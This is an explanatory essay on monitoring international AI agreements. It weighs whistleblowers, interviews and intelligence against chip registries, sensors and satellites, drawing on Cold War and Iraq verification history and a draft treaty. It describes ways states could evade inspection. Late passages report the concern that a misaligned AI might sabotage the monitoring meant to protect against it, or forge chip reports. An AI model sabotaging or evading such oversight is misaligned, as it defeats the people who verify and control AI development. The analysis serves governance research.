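American codebreakers identified some of the spies from intercepted Soviet wartime cables. Their evidence led to Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950. Hall was never tried, partly because prosecutors would have had to reveal the codebreaking. Intelligence used for verification often has this problem. A government can act on secret evidence by itself, but it may be unable to show it to a court or a treaty partner without exposing the source.

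Flyorov's clue would be less useful today. AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons, so a researcher who stops publishing may just have changed jobs. A completed training run also releases no radioactive debris that other countries could detect. Soviet scientists needed four more years to use what Fuchs had told them, but a spy inside an AI project could do more immediate damage, as Larks's remark about thumb drives implies.

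### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no provision for routine inspections. The Soviet Union had signed it but secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian medical work. In April 1979, anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. US intelligence had satellite images and reports from émigrés, and the US government accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. But the evidence was ambiguous enough that Matthew Meselson, a prominent American biologist, found the meat explanation plausible.

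The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British officials confronted the Soviet government with his account, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992. That year President Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

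Meselson then led a team to Sverdlovsk to investigate. They interviewed victims' families, mapped where the victims had been during the day and compared the map with wind records. Most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military facility on 2 April 1979. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB, and these showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria. The wind records were decisive only because people remembered where the victims had been and had saved the physical evidence.

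Of the three cases, this one is the most similar to AI, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, just as the same chips can run permitted or forbidden training. Satellite images could show the buildings but not what they were used for.

The Soviet biological weapons programme also suggests that a large secret may not leak quickly. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Pasechnik defected 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. If 1,000 people understood the programme's purpose, that would be one senior defection in 14,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 1,000 knowledgeable staff would have only about a 7 percent chance of losing one to the other side each year. American AI researchers can resign and travel freely, so they are probably much more likely to talk than Soviet scientists were, though this might not be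 true of researchers in a closed military project.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited its declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They mainly checked that declared nuclear material was still there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists worked on uranium enrichment at undeclared sites and even in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

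After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution of April 1991 gave inspectors much wider powers. An Iraqi engineer who had defected described a project to enrich uranium with calutrons, large magnetic devices that the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and later abandoned. Satellites had photographed large metal discs, which specialists now recognised as parts of calutrons. On 28 June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots at inspectors trying to reach the equipment, but the inspectors photographed the trucks taking it away. In September, another team found documents on weapon design in Baghdad. When the inspectors refused to give up the documents, Iraqi forces surrounded them in a car park for four days.

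Iraq kept some secrets until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then gave inspectors a large collection of documents that it said it had found on Kamel's chicken farm. It also admitted to a 1990 plan to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under international inspection.

The agency responded to its failure in Iraq with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in May 1997. Countries that accept it must declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, since traces of enriched uranium may remain after someone has removed the equipment.

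An AI inspectorate could repeat the agency's original mistake by verifying every declared training run but missing an undeclared one next door. Wider access would help, but Iraq accepted it after losing a war, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept inspections on such terms.

Iraq also shows the danger of false testimony. Around 2000, an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball told German officials that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, used the story at the United Nations in February 2003 to argue for action against Iraq. The laboratories did not exist, and the engineer later admitted that he had lied. Satellite images had contradicted his account by showing a wall where trucks would have needed to pass, but analysts had already made up their minds and explained the wall away.

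### Spying on AI projects

Bostrom expected intelligence agencies to start watching AI researchers once prestigious scientists took superintelligence seriously. Agencies now appear to be interested in the whole industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had a close personal relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had said that Nvidia had counted all of Megaspeed's chips, and this relationship is a further reason for someone else to check the count. Separately, Free Press Journal reports the arrest of a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive discussions in an OpenAI meeting room, though it does not say who, if anyone, was behind it.

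An intelligence service can collect a lot of information and still miss important developments. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek had published a technical report on the underlying base model a few weeks earlier, and officials could have had some warning from reading it, without recruiting any informants.

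The two sides also face different obstacles. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) considers China's task easier because American companies have weak security and the United States is an open society. Chinese developers have close ties to their government, which can watch its citizens with few restrictions. But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American analysts can study those models without spying.

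### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes making this mutual surveillance part of a deterrence strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It resembles the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which each side refrained from a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, however, states would sabotage a rival's apparent bid for AI dominance before it succeeded.

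Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence would probably dominate the others. In their account, major powers understand this, so they watch one another's projects and would rather attack than accept defeat. They could begin with cyberattacks and, if necessary, use missiles against data centres. Each state would expect this response and so would have reason not to seek sole control. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to communicate, develop verification methods, and build data centres away from cities.

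An article in AI Frontiers objects that states cannot observe AI progress well enough for this to work. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm could put a state ahead without any visible construction. Progress might also come too quickly for a spy's report to reach decision-makers in time, and development is spread over many companies and sites. Spying is also provocative, because an agent who can report on a rival's progress may be able to steal the technology.

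With poor observation, the United States might miss a new Chinese model design, or it might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack without cause. Suppose a rival makes a real bid for dominance in 5 percent of years, and analysts detect 80 percent of these bids but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. A reported bid then has only about a 30 percent chance of being real. If the government waits for a second, independent source with the same accuracy to agree, that chance rises to 77 percent, but the government then acts on only 64 percent of real bids.

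The stakes would make it hard to wait. If a government thinks that being dominated is ten times as bad as launching a needless attack, it should attack whenever it believes there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that the bid is real. The first report alone would meet that threshold, even though about seven in ten such attacks would be mistakes. A government that values dominance ten times as much as it fears sabotage also has reason to make a secret bid for dominance unless the chance of being stopped is above 10 in 11, or about 91 percent. MAIM therefore needs a very high detection rate and very few false alarms.

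Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Their argument relies on the "relative ease" of cyber espionage and sabotage, and they say states need ways to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones. They expect AI-assisted verification to help in the far future, when development may need fewer computers or be less centralised. AI Frontiers replies that such tools might arrive only after a rival has passed the critical point.

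Relying on espionage is reasonable for large projects at American companies, given how much outsiders have learned about them. It is much less convincing for a closed state project, for which the Soviet biological weapons programme is the more worrying precedent. Communication between rivals would help mainly with false alarms. A government building an ordinary cloud service has good reason to prove this to a rival that might otherwise attack the data centre, provided the proof does not help the rival choose targets.

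## Which method works better for which task?

The three monitoring tasks differ in how much the monitor already knows. Someone tracking the leading projects or checking a declared developer knows whom to watch, while someone looking for undeclared work may not even know which country to search.

| Task | Organisational methods | Technical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking leaders | Good for plans and unreleased models, because staff know about them first. Weak for exact comparisons, because companies and governments can mislead. | Good for the size of a project, because outsiders can estimate its chips and power. Weak for its abilities, because better algorithms leave no such trace. |
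| Checking declared developers | Necessary for rules about decisions, because the evidence is in messages and memories. Weak alone for rules about training, because nobody can watch the calculations. | Potentially best for rules about compute, code and models, because software can check far more than people can read. Not yet reliable against a hostile state. |
| Finding undeclared work | Best available for small or well-hidden sites, because one informant may be enough. Unreliable, because silence proves little. | Good for unconcealed sites with about 10,000 chips or more, because their cooling equipment stands out. Poor for smaller sites, because they look like ordinary buildings. |

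### The contested verdicts

Chip counts should show roughly which developers are ahead, unless somebody keeps a major algorithmic discovery secret. Not everyone agrees, since a better algorithm can make up for a lack of hardware. AI Frontiers gives the example of DeepSeek, which developed R1 with much less infrastructure than leading American models needed. But when such a discovery spreads, developers with the most chips benefit from it too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests that those developers may keep the most capable models.

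Hardware monitoring is a poorer guide to how fast a project is improving. If AI systems do much of the research at one company and little at another, the two could progress at very different rates with the same hardware. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient to measure how far AI has automated AI research. It recommends better access to indicators of this automation, many of which would have to come from inside the companies.

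For declared developers, the dispute is over how much of the monitoring people should do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) assesses 28 ways to verify a ban on certain kinds of AI research, and favours automated methods for known organisations, such as having an AI review all their code. Inspectors would still need to interview staff and read their messages, because the two approaches suit different rules. A program can read every file and report only that one of them contains a forbidden training algorithm, but it could not easily establish why a manager ignored an alert. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the automated review always ran and that nobody had tricked the AI doing it.

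Cheaper options provide weaker evidence. A company could keep records and hand over selected ones on request, which Scher considers more palatable than resident auditors but less convincing. It could also have five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that no banned research is under way, but Scher expects this to fail against a highly competent violator. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

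Whether monitors can find undeclared work depends on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. One image classifier they cite found every site above that size in its test and missed all four below it. A site for 10,000 H100s fits in a fairly small building, but it needs cooling towers that such buildings rarely have. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 6,400-chip run in the earlier illustration would fall below the 10-megawatt threshold.

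That line is uncertain. It rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that data centres need ventilation technicians and hardware vendors, any of whom might reveal an undeclared site. But smaller sites employ fewer people, so a leak is less likely. Organisational methods are still the best option for small hidden sites, mainly because technical methods are even less effective there.

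### Consent, secrets, cost and deception

Some organisational methods and some technical ones need consent. Satellites and spies can work without it, but aircraft need access to a country's airspace, auditors and sensors need the owner to let them in, and getting power records requires the utility's cooperation. Employees can blow the whistle without their employer's agreement, but Baker and colleagues think a formal programme would work better with it. Inspectors could then meet employees regularly in person, which would make the employees harder to silence.

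Technical methods are better at protecting trade secrets, because engineers can limit what an instrument reports, whereas a human auditor cannot forget a valuable algorithm after seeing it. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually combine a human's flexibility with a memory that inspectors can wipe.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that limiting the output would fully solve the problem. Even reports that contained only totals could, over time, show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could store this information and analyse it later with better tools. Governments that fear this will restrict monitoring, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more access. A more powerful monitoring system could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

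Organisational methods are mostly ready to use. Scher considers whistleblowing, interviews and ordinary intelligence gathering straightforward to implement, while methods that check how chips are used still need significant research. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a technical scheme that would require special hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides had verified. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise measurements might need a sensor for every AI chip, or millions of sensors in total. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

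Companies can try to cheat both human inspectors and monitoring built into chips, but a flaw in the chips could do more damage and be harder to fix. By bribing an inspector, a company can hide what happens at the sites that inspector visits until a colleague takes over. A security flaw in a chip might let the company falsify reports from every chip of that type, and the only remedy might be to replace them.

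States can also deceive analysts without tampering with monitoring equipment. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which China spreads false information that it is behind in AI, so that the United States sees no reason to sabotage it. A misleading research paper would be easier to produce than a misleading chip inventory, provided inspectors could count the chips themselves.

### Privacy and power

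Organisational monitoring includes both the least and the most intrusive options. A whistleblower channel affects few people other than those who choose to use it. But Scher also lists monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure workplaces that ban personal phones, and sting operations. The number of people who might face such measures depends on who counts as a researcher. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate, but including all software engineers would raise it to tens of millions.

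Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these methods to repress political opponents or suppress legitimate research. For example, a government could label a critic in a university computer science department a high-risk researcher and then read the critic's messages. A rule limiting inspectors to banned research would offer little protection if the same government decided what was banned.

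Lie detection, in which Bostrom placed some hope, is particularly contentious. Baker and colleagues accept that a reliable method would strengthen interviews but do not recommend developing one, because governments could abuse it. Scher lists research into it as an option but notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs, the best-known method today, are reliable for screening.

Technical monitoring becomes more intrusive when it has to cover smaller amounts of compute. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI. Tracking AI chips would therefore disturb far fewer businesses than inspecting every data centre. But if people could pool gaming computers to train a dangerous model, monitors might have to watch equipment in private homes.

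Scher and Thiergart think the danger from AI would outweigh the drawbacks of monitoring in most cases. This is reasonable if the alternative is a serious risk of human extinction, but someone who considers that risk remote has little reason to accept government monitoring of their home computer.

Some technical methods also give power to whoever runs them. If a chip can be disabled when its owner breaks a rule, the person who controls that function could shut down a business rival or a whole country's AI services. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action and monitoring only large operations that use thousands of chips. That threshold would leave most people unmonitored, but governments would face pressure to lower it as training becomes more efficient.

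### Where the two kinds depend on each other

Monitoring with instruments still requires trust in people, because technicians install the instruments and analysts interpret the readings. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the tests continue.

Auditors depend on technical records, so a company that supplies its own logs can influence an audit by choosing which ones to hand over, even if the auditor is honest. Scher suggests comparing company records with something outsiders can verify, such as a released product. For example, logs that show only small training runs would look suspicious if the company then released a model that must have needed a large one.

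Using technical and organisational methods together can make evasion harder. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies know how to do this, so the state might have to tell one of them about the project, which would create new potential informants.

### How much is a warning worth?

Suppose a regulator monitors 200 sites, one of which breaks the rules. An instrument flags 95 percent of violators and 5 percent of compliant sites. On average, it produces 0.95 correct flags and about 10 false ones, so about 9 percent of its flags are correct. Inspectors catch 90 percent of violators and wrongly accuse 2 percent of compliant sites. If they inspected all 200 sites without using the instrument, about 18 percent of their accusations would be correct.

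Now suppose the regulator accuses a site only if both the instrument and the inspection indicate a violation. It catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 percent, of violators, and wrongly accuses 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 percent, of compliant sites. About 81 percent of its accusations are right. It also has to inspect only the sites the instrument flags, about 11 instead of 200.

If the regulator instead acts when either method flags a site, it misses a violator only when both methods do, so it catches 1 − (0.05 × 0.10), or 99.5 percent, of violators. But it also acts against about 14 compliant sites, and only about 7 percent of the sites it flags are violators.

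These combined figures assume that the two methods make errors independently, which would be wrong if both used the same log from the site's operator. Suppose 1 percent of compliant sites, or about two, have a corrupted log that triggers a false alarm from both methods, while each method's overall error rates stay the same. If the regulator accuses a site only when both methods flag it, the share of correct accusations falls from 81 percent to about 29 percent.

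If the errors overlap as much as possible, the second method adds nothing. Accusing a site only when both methods flag it gives the same results as inspecting every site, with 90 percent of violators caught and 18 percent of accusations right. Accusing a site when either method flags it gives the same results as using the instrument alone. An inspection is therefore much more valuable if the inspectors gather their own evidence, for instance by visiting unannounced and counting the chips.

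Which rule is better depends on what a warning leads to. The regulator can tolerate being wrong nine times out of ten if the only result is another visit, but even being right 81 percent of the time may not be enough if the result is sanctions or a military strike.

Governments have disagreed before about how much uncertainty to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but no measurement showed that either number was correct. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not cover underground tests.

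### The case for relying mainly on chips

Chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. The UN document reports that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms make the high-speed memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chip circuits. With so few companies involved, inspectors could realistically register every new chip at the factory. If that failed, governments could stop production.

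A chip registry also does not rely on engineers to report violations. A government can frighten them into silence, but the chip factory will still have a record of what it shipped. Koopmanschap and Barten think the registry would remain workable even if dangerous training required fewer chips, because inspectors would track each chip individually.

Chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, but could trace only 15 percent to a specific building. However, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly because the chips are in enormous data centres or appear in sales records.

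Even if that estimate is right, the remaining 1.5 percent of 20.2 million would be about 303,000 chips, nearly twice as many as the larger illustrative run needs. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. Counting chips is therefore a good way to limit how large a secret project can be, but it cannot show that no such project exists.

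### The case for relying mainly on people

A state might obey every limit on chips and still discover a way to train dangerous models with far fewer chips. Scher cites research by Peter Barnett which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

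The people who can make such discoveries are much rarer than the chips. They also know the work's purpose, which an instrument may never reveal. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) expects employees and contractors to see many AI risks before auditors or regulators do. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* considers people the most likely source of leaks in any secret project. Such leaks threaten a government's own project but help it investigate a rival's.

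A ban would also discourage many researchers from taking part. Scher informally guesses that it would reduce frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, depending on how credible enforcement was. Employees who believed the work was illegal might be more willing to report it. However, a state running a secret project could protect its researchers from punishment and punish anyone who talked.

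A secret team may need many more than eight chips to find out which ideas are useful because, as Scher notes, many ideas work well in small experiments but fail in large models. A larger experiment would be easier to detect.

Aaron Scher contributed to both papers, but they address different questions. The earlier one, written with Thiergart, covers how to locate the hardware for large training runs and recommends tracking chips. The later one covers how to find forbidden research and prioritises whistleblowers and intelligence. Both recommendations are sensible. Tracking chips should have priority while the main danger comes from large training runs, but whistleblowers and intelligence should come first if small teams can make dangerous progress with little compute.

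### How more capable AI would change monitoring

AI systems could reduce the number of people who know about a project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of disclosing a secret in a given year, a project of 287 people would have about a 94 percent chance of a leak that year. If automation reduced the staff to 20, the chance would fall to about 18 percent. The project would still need people to build and maintain the data centre, although they might not understand what it was for.

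Baker and colleagues suggest that automated engineers could replace some of the lost human witnesses. Developers would have to train them to refuse forbidden work and report it. A violator could remove this behaviour, but would need people to do so, and any of them might disclose it. Scher points out that monitoring AI workers would also raise fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring human researchers. However, anyone with the weights can copy an AI researcher, and small models may run on unmonitored hardware.

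*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers it plausible that a company would hide its progress if AI researchers could produce extremely powerful systems within a few months. It also says this might not work, because the company might need customers to use its latest model in order to improve it, and employees might be more likely to leak such an important discovery.

AI could both help and hinder intelligence services. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood the world with false information, making human sources more valuable. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where spies will operate.

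AI could also improve the technical search for hidden sites. *AI and ISR* describes how machine learning may help armies find concealed missile launchers by picking out faint signals from large amounts of data. Similar systems might detect a data centre by combining data on its power use and deliveries with satellite images, even if none of these would look suspicious alone. But they would still need evidence to work from, and 100 chips in a shipping container may produce very little.

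Scher and Thiergart worry that highly capable AI would overwhelm protections designed for a world without it. They cite a security study by Nevo and colleagues, in which the most dangerous attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Few states can organise such an attack today. If AI systems were as capable as human experts, a major state operation might use 100,000 such systems instead of 1,000 people.

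An attack on that scale could find flaws in chips faster than manufacturers could replace them. AI might also break the cryptography that protects a monitor's messages, or invent a way to make advanced chips without the companies that inspectors watch. Defenders could use AI to strengthen their systems, but Scher and Thiergart warn that a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, might sabotage the monitoring it was supposed to protect. They think designing methods now to withstand superintelligence is probably futile.

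This is a strong objection to relying for decades on a device that engineers install once. It is a weaker objection to simple physical checks, because a superintelligent system could forge a signed message from a chip but could not train on chips that inspectors had disconnected and locked away. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave too much doubt. Inspectors would still have to find all the chips first, and they might have little time. According to Scher, a secret project needs only compute if AI can do the research without human experts. Each missed data centre would then be more dangerous, and fewer people could report it.

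## How could the two be combined in an international agreement?

A state that signs an AI agreement with a rival needs evidence of compliance that holds up even if one source fails. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six "layers" of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The three organisational layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

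Each layer should be able to check a whole agreement by itself, so it has to catch false declarations, declared work that breaks the rules, undeclared work on known machines, and hidden sites. Whistleblowers could in principle report any of these, but a technical layer has to combine several tools. Signed logs from the chips could reveal everything except hidden sites, whose logs would never reach an inspector. The chip-based layer therefore also needs chips that stop working unless their permission to run is regularly renewed. The layers that use taps and sensors would instead track chips from the factory until they are destroyed, or lock whole servers in the same way.

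| Layer | Kind | Main weakness | What can help cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Technical | One design flaw can affect every chip of that type | Separate devices that do not trust the chip, and staff who would know about tampering |
| Network taps | Technical | Some traffic between chips may be out of reach | Re-running a sample of the declared work |
| Power and other sensors | Technical | Small amounts of undeclared work fit within the margin of error | Logs from the chips themselves |
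| Whistleblower programmes | Organisational | A small, loyal team may stay silent | Instruments, which do not depend on anyone's loyalty |
| Interviews | Organisational | Staff may lie convincingly | Records that contradict their answers |
| National intelligence | Mostly organisational | Other countries cannot easily check it | Inspections of the sites it identifies |

Some combinations let a layer catch violations it would otherwise miss. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read some of what their employer has declared. Suppose a company declared that a cluster had been idle all spring. An engineer who had used it every day would know from reading the declaration that the company had lied, and she could tell an inspector at one of their regular meetings. Without the declaration, she might never have suspected that her ordinary work was a violation.

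Intelligence services can also supply leads that an international inspectorate would miss. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. In an AI agreement, a country with a weak intelligence service might trust the United States and China to watch each other closely, since each would have its own reasons to do so.

Some of the six layers could fail together, so they provide fewer than six independent chances of detecting cheating. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that locking chips is only partly a separate safeguard, because inspectors would first have to find the chip factories and perhaps older clusters by ordinary means. The tap and sensor layers could rely on the same trusted computers for their analysis. A government that threatens its engineers weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Two layers of different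 kinds are therefore probably more useful than three of the same kind.

### What engineers still have to build

The organisational layers need no new technology. For the technical layers, engineers have to find or design suitable taps and sensors, make tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and build small computing clusters that both sides trust. Researchers need better tests to detect code and data designed to fool a re-run. Checking that a chip's circuits match the design its maker disclosed is also an open problem.

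According to Baker and colleagues, most of these problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They cite $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and a further $2–10 million expected for hardware methods in 2025. A mistake in the chips could cost far more. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 by one estimate, and replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Such mistakes are common. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's hardware security technologies in 2024.

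To avoid this, Baker and colleagues would run small pilots, then have world-class security teams attack the designs before mass production starts. The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But the participants were cooperating, so the pilot is weak evidence that the technology would withstand a hostile state.

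*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites time estimates from a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues. Developing on-chip tools that could resist a state cheating in secret would take two to five years, though weaker versions might be ready in months. Producing new chips with these tools might then take four years. Scher's team thinks retrofitting existing chips could take only one or two years if inspectors already know where the chips are. Added together, these estimates mean that secure on-chip monitoring would take three to nine years from the start of a serious effort.

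### A draft agreement to halt frontier training

Baker and colleagues leave open which rules an agreement should impose. Scher's team wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute DeepSeek used for R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to existing models.

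Each member country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Governments would use sales records, power data, mandatory reports, informants and their intelligence services to find the chips. Large data centres could stay where they were, but the owners of some small clusters would have to move them and use them remotely. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or stop making AI chips.

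Once the chips were in declared facilities, inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and re-runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing. If these methods did not provide enough assurance, the owners would have to switch the chips off.

The 16-chip limit fits the training thresholds well, since sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. But inspectors may struggle to detect clusters that small. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. For the smallest clusters, inspectors would depend heavily on domestic authorities, who work for the government that might be cheating. Baker and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by covering only operations with thousands of chips, but their approach would miss anything smaller.

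The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would gradually make any limit on compute ineffective. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² after a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. A technical body would ban or monitor work on better training methods for general models, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

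Most of the evidence about research would come from people. Governments would interview researchers, run whistleblower programmes and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also read the code for permitted training runs above 10²² FLOP, which could use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

Scher's team proposes tracking researchers, and says that an authoritarian government could misuse this. Bostrom similarly suggested that agencies identify capable researchers and map who communicates with whom. He mainly wanted to find undeclared projects, while Scher's team also wants to check that known researchers are obeying a ban. The team's summary of the research checks does not mention mapping contacts, but an intelligence service would probably map them anyway.

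Whistleblowers would have protected reporting channels from the start, including during the 120-day search for chips. This is sensible, because technicians moving equipment into declared facilities would be well placed to notice if someone set some of it aside.

A member that suspected a hidden site could request a search, known as a challenge inspection. An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would decide whether to approve it. The council's "proactive" decisions require consensus, so if approving an inspection counts as one, either country could block a search of its own territory.

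The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher's team used as a model for these inspections, avoids the problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it. Under the same rule with only two members, neither could stop an inspection alone.

### From a gap in the records to a finding

Suppose an agreement like this is in force, and a company has declared a data centre with 8,000 H100s. Its next quarterly register lists only 7,200, and the inspectorate has received no transfer notice or destruction certificate for the other 800. The discrepancy could be due to a clerical error, a theft or a secret project, and the chip records alone don't show which.

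When the inspectorate asks for clarification, the company replies that the chips broke down one by one over the past three months and that a recycling firm destroyed them. This answer is organisational evidence that the company broke a procedural rule, because the draft agreement requires owners to treat broken chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction. The company has admitted to that breach, but it may or may not also be hiding chips.

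Inspectors visit the recycling firm and find the crushed remains of 300 chips with matching serial numbers. They then read a sealed power meter at the data centre. If chips fail one by one, the site's power use should fall gradually. Instead, it fell by 0.7 megawatts in a single weekend, about what 500 chips and their cooling would use. This technical evidence makes the company's story about the remaining 500 chips very hard to believe, but the meter cannot show where they went.

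The inspectors interview everyone who worked that weekend, separately and in private. The managers repeat the story about breakdowns. Two loading-bay workers say they packed working machines onto lorries, and one remembers the driver asking for directions to a cold-storage warehouse. The organisational evidence is decisive at this step because the inspectors now know where to look, but it still needs confirmation.

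In a challenge inspection of the warehouse, inspectors find 500 chips with the missing serial numbers, connected and running. This settles the main question, because the draft requires members to declare any cluster of that size, whatever its use.

Proving what the chips were doing is harder. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, they could have completed about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, enough for an illegal training run. But the operators have wiped the storage, so to establish that they trained a model, the inspectors would need a surviving checkpoint, a copy of the logs or testimony from someone who took part.

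The inspectors must also determine whether the government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at who reported the violation. A government should be able to notice missing chips on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report them could indicate either complicity or incompetence. Because of this ambiguity, inspectors have reason to look for evidence of orders or payments before blaming the state.

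If the loading-bay workers had said nothing, the inspectorate's only evidence would have been 500 missing chips and a doubtful explanation. For ambiguous cases like this, Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses: a focused investigation, more intrusive monitoring of particular sites, a temporary pause of some clusters, and partial penalties. The inspectorate could therefore put pressure on the company without claiming to have proved that it ran a secret project.

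### Would states accept such a system?

Governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into buildings full of commercial and military secrets, but Scher's team argues that governments have accepted similar intrusions before. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of certain missile facilities for thirteen years under a 1987 treaty, and the START I treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The draft also gives countries a strong incentive to join, because members would refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. Military and intelligence data centres could use more automated monitoring and allow foreigners less physical access.

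These precedents are only partly reassuring. Under the 1987 treaty, inspectors continuously monitored a missile factory from outside, checking vehicles large enough to carry a missile. An inspector outside a data centre could measure its power use and network traffic, but would learn little about which model it is training. Lighter checks on military sites might persuade governments to sign, but they would also make those sites the best places to break the agreement.

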